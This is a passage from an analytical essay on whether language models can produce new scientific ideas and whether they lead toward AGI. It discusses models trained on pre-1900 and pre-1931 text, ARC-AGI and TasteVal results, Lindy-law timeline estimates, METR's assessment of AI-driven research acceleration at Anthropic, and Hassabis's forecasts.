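Machina Mirabilis is a model with 3.3 billion weights, trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. When given descriptions of landmark experiments, it sometimes produced statements that resemble later physics, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but its developer considered it too small to reason properly. The statement about light is also less surprising because Isaac Newton thought that light was made of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss his view at length. Einstein's contribution in 1905 was to connect the energy of each particle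 with the light's frequency and to derive predictions that physicists could test.

Whoever writes the questions can also give away part of the answer. A physicist in 1899 had to pick the few results that mattered out of thousands of puzzling ones, and that was a good part of the work. A modern experimenter already knows which results to describe and which of the model's answers to keep. If a model makes a hundred different guesses about light and one is right, a reader who knows modern physics will notice the right one, which a reader in 1899 would have had no reason to prefer. Lucky answers in pass@*k* pose the same problem.

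Talkie is larger, with 13 billion weights, and was trained on text published before 1931. Its developers tested whether it could write programs in Python, a language created about sixty years later. Given some examples in its context window, it wrote a few very simple programs correctly. In one case, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it wrote the function that decodes it, which requires little more than changing a plus to a minus. Talkie did learn something absent from its training data, though only something very small.

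Text written after the cutoff date is hard to keep out of the training data. A library may list a reprint under the date of its first edition, which can let in a modern introduction, or it may give a modern book the wrong date and let in the whole volume. Talkie's developers found that their models had information about the presidency of Franklin Roosevelt, which began in 1933. They also used a modern language model to judge Talkie's answers when they trained it to hold a conversation, which may have passed on later habits of thought. This leakage makes it doubtful that a model's successes are its own, though it doesn't explain why a model fails.

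The failures are hard to interpret for a different reason. The computation needed to train a transformer is about six operations per weight per token. For Machina Mirabilis, that is

6 × 3.3 × 10^9 × 22 × 10^9 ≈ 4 × 10^20.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, some 700 times as many as training Machina Mirabilis, and nobody expected GPT-3 to discover relativity. A model as small as Machina Mirabilis struggles with hard physics even when its training text includes modern textbooks, so its failure to invent modern physics is almost no evidence about whether larger models could. A failure would be informative only if the model could solve comparably hard problems whose key ideas do appear in its training text. It may be impossible to train such a model on text from before 1900, because the 22 billion tokens used for Machina Mirabilis are less than a thousandth of what current models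 are trained on, and only a limited amount of text survives from that time.

The mathematical results of 2026 avoid some of these difficulties. Every model's training data ends at some date, and with a theorem first proved after that date, the model is in the same position as Talkie with Python. The models that proved the October results were large and capable, and their training data could not have included a published proof, because none existed. These results don't show whether a model could have thought of the question, since in nearly every case people had stated the conjecture decades before.

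### Unfamiliar tasks and new hypotheses

François Chollet would not take the proofs as strong evidence of intelligence. He argues that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or building knowledge into the system. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, given what it already knew. If two people reach the same strength at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten thousand, the first is the better learner. A model trained on huge numbers of mathematical problems is in this respect like the second player.

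The ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. In ARC-AGI-3, reading about similar games is of limited help, because the system has to discover the rules for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard program and 99.9% in OpenAI's. These scores are therefore better evidence on Chollet's question than any theorem. They show that a language model can form and use ideas about a small world it has never seen, at least when a program keeps track of what the model has found out.

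A model's learning efficiency depends on whether the trillions of tokens it trained on count as practice. Chollet's definition takes earlier experience into account, which makes the model look less efficient. Learning after training matters more to someone who wants to know what the finished system can do.

The ideas a player needs in these environments are also much simpler than the concepts a scientist has to form. A player who thinks that a red tile opens a door can test that in one move. The thought experiment about a model that has never read any linear algebra involves material that is unfamiliar in a much deeper way, so ARC scores can't settle it.

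Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific objection in *LLMs can't jump*. He grants that the models are good at finding patterns in data and deriving consequences from assumptions, but argues that they cannot make the leap to a new hypothesis that neither the data nor the earlier theory implies. His main example is Einstein's route to general relativity. Einstein imagined that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight, and took this as a sign that gravity and acceleration are closely connected. He had no large collection of anomalous measurements to infer the theory from, and he could not deduce it from Newton's.

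This no longer looks right as a claim about all leaps. Nothing in the earlier mathematics implied that a chain of theta lifts should have √*X* links, or that a strange recursive code would settle the Unique Games Conjecture. In each case, a model had to propose an idea and then test it. Finding a proof nearly always involves such guesses, even though the finished proof contains only deductions.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. In mathematics, the models had a fixed target and could check their guesses, whereas Einstein chose which assumption of physics to give up without being asked, and waited years for observations that could test the result. A fair test of Zahavy's claim would be to give a model a field where the accepted theory has flaws nobody has spelled out, and see whether the model proposes a better theory that later experiments confirm.

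## If AGI needs a new method, were language models a dead end?

If LLMs lack something that an AGI needs, such as a way to keep learning or to propose theories nobody asked for, then scale alone would not be enough. But the strongest version of the "dead end" claim is that work on LLMs brings nobody closer to AGI and may even delay it. That would also require LLMs to be of little use in finding or building whatever comes next.

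### How new would the method have to be?

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to people who say that AGI needs a "new paradigm" and conclude that it must be far off. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he grants the premise and asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need. He dates the main steps towards today's models as follows:

| Date | Advance |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
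| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer and LLMs |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on human preferences |
| 2024 | Chains of thought |

Alexander treats this as a family tree and asks which of these ancestors an AGI would share with LLMs. He thinks an AGI would very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and probably deep learning too. As Alexander reads them, LeCun thinks the field went wrong only at LLMs, while Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. LeCun's approach may branch off even later than Alexander suggests, since his group's recent world models are transformers.

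To estimate the wait for the next big advance, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures follow if the present is equally likely to be any point in the gap between two advances. The chance of waiting more than *r* further years is then

*t*/(*t* + *r*).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the advance comes within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five. Alexander points out that people who expect LLMs alone to reach AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

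The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, so its forecast is imprecise. It also estimates when *some* large advance will arrive, which may not be the one AGI requires. Alexander thinks the rule, if anything, overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI is starting to contribute to the research.

He also expects companies to exploit a new method quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and they now have the computers. This argument is convincing for a method that mainly needs computation, but less so for one that has to learn from slow experience, such as Sutton's example of building a company over ten years.

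### Could language models find their successor?

An LLM could help produce AGI without being part of it, if it were good enough at AI research to find a better method. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, told Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs.

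LLMs are better suited to AI research than to most sciences. An agent can write a new training method, try it on a small network and measure the result within hours, without needing a laboratory or patients. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose such experiments, using eight open-ended problems on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. In a published sample problem, the researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of web text from a pool about ten times as large, so that a small model trained on them predicts high-quality text in nine languages.

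The model being tested describes an experiment but writes no code. A second model, the same one in every run, carries out the experiment on a single H100 chip and reports the results. The first model then designs the next experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and a model needed 20, the model scores 2.

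Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and have doubled every three months since then.

The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. Scores based on what the models achieved with the full 40 hours doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two trends are compatible if progress on a problem levels off. When an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a slightly better model can save all 20. A score of 2.3 therefore does not mean the model's ideas were 2.3 times as good.

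Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check 540 of the submissions for novelty. None contained a structural component that was missing from the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent a new way of learning, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could, and only weak support for Marblestone's doubts.

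Finding a successor to LLMs would also require good judgement about which problems to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test because it gives models the problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that judgement in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers with each other. Models may also depend on having a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their problems, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect.

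### How much faster is AI research going?

The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

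From this, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That figure is about 80% of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive model.

The effect on researchers' own work would have to be much larger, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve because developers use more computation and because they find better methods. If each normally accounts for half the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total:

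½ + ½ × 3 = 2.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays the same, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12.

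All of this depends on how one measures progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

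Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would rather have AIs do its research without humans than have the best human researchers do it without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. If they are right, LLMs could lead to AGI even if no LLM ever becomes AGI itself.

But neither TasteVal nor the estimate for Anthropic measures whether models can find a new paradigm. METR's figure comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it mostly shows how quickly existing LLMs are getting better at such tasks. A promising new design might at first do worse on these tasks than the LLMs it could later replace, and an automated researcher that kept only changes that raised the score would discard it. A company could therefore improve its language models twice as fast without getting any closer to a design that could replace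 them.

### Did language models crowd out better ideas?

François Chollet said that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years because leading companies had stopped publishing their most advanced research and LLMs had drawn attention away from everything else.

DeepMind's history gives his second reason some support. Its best-known early work relied on reinforcement learning, but after ChatGPT came out, DeepMind and Google's other AI group "scrambled to pivot", as Transformer puts it. An older precedent is the perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. By 1971 most of the field preferred to write rules by hand. In Alexander's timeline, 43 years separate networks with several layers from modern deep learning. Slow computers probably explain much of that gap, but researchers did neglect an idea that turned out to be right.

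Alexander says companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. He expects that if scaling stopped working, progress would resume after a few months of confusion in which companies tried proposals "they already have lying around". This assumes that somebody has been developing those proposals. Neural networks needed decades of work by a minority of researchers before they beat the alternatives, and if Chollet is right, too few people are now doing similar work on new paradigms.

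The success of LLMs has also attracted money to their rivals. Transformer reports these sums:

| Company | Led or founded by | Raised | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Over $1 billion | World models that predict the results of actions, eventually in office work as well as the physical world |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Over $1 billion | Superintelligence that learns from its own experience, without imitating human data |
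| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1 billion | World models that generate interactive scenes |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | $310 million | General-purpose world models |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | $13.5 million | New scientific ideas from a language model combined with symbolic methods |

Investors put in these sums even though AMI Labs had no plans for revenue and Ineffable Intelligence had no product. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. So it is hard to argue that world models and reinforcement learning lack money today, though they may have lost several years.

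The complaint fits symbolic methods better, since Unreasonable Labs raised only about a seventy-fifth as much as Silver did. Its early results are not a strong argument for more funding. According to the company, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it proposed a similar design. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

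A successor might still share very little with LLMs. Sutton and Silver want systems that learn from their own actions from the start, and Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that people will invent an AGI with no LLM in it. Neither approach would need a language model's weights or the text it was trained on.

Even so, such a system could run on computers that companies bought to train LLMs, and its developers would probably use LLM agents to write code and run experiments. If Sutton and Byrnes are right, that is strong evidence that an LLM won't be the core of an AGI, but much weaker evidence that LLMs didn't help people build one. Chollet is right only if neglecting other research delayed AGI by more than LLMs sped it up.

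### Hassabis's even odds

Demis Hassabis thinks there is a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, but he does not expect a long delay. According to Transformer, he thinks existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI in two to three years, down from his estimate of three to five earlier in the year, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

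Alexander's rule gives a rough idea of how well the two statements fit together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nothing is missing, and a 50% chance that AGI needs exactly one more idea as big as the transformer. The chance that all the necessary ideas exist within three years is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

It would be lower if two such ideas were missing, and somebody would still have to turn them into a working system. So to be confident of AGI in two to three years, Hassabis must expect either that the missing ideas are smaller than the transformer or that researchers will find them faster than they found earlier ones, perhaps with the help of language models.
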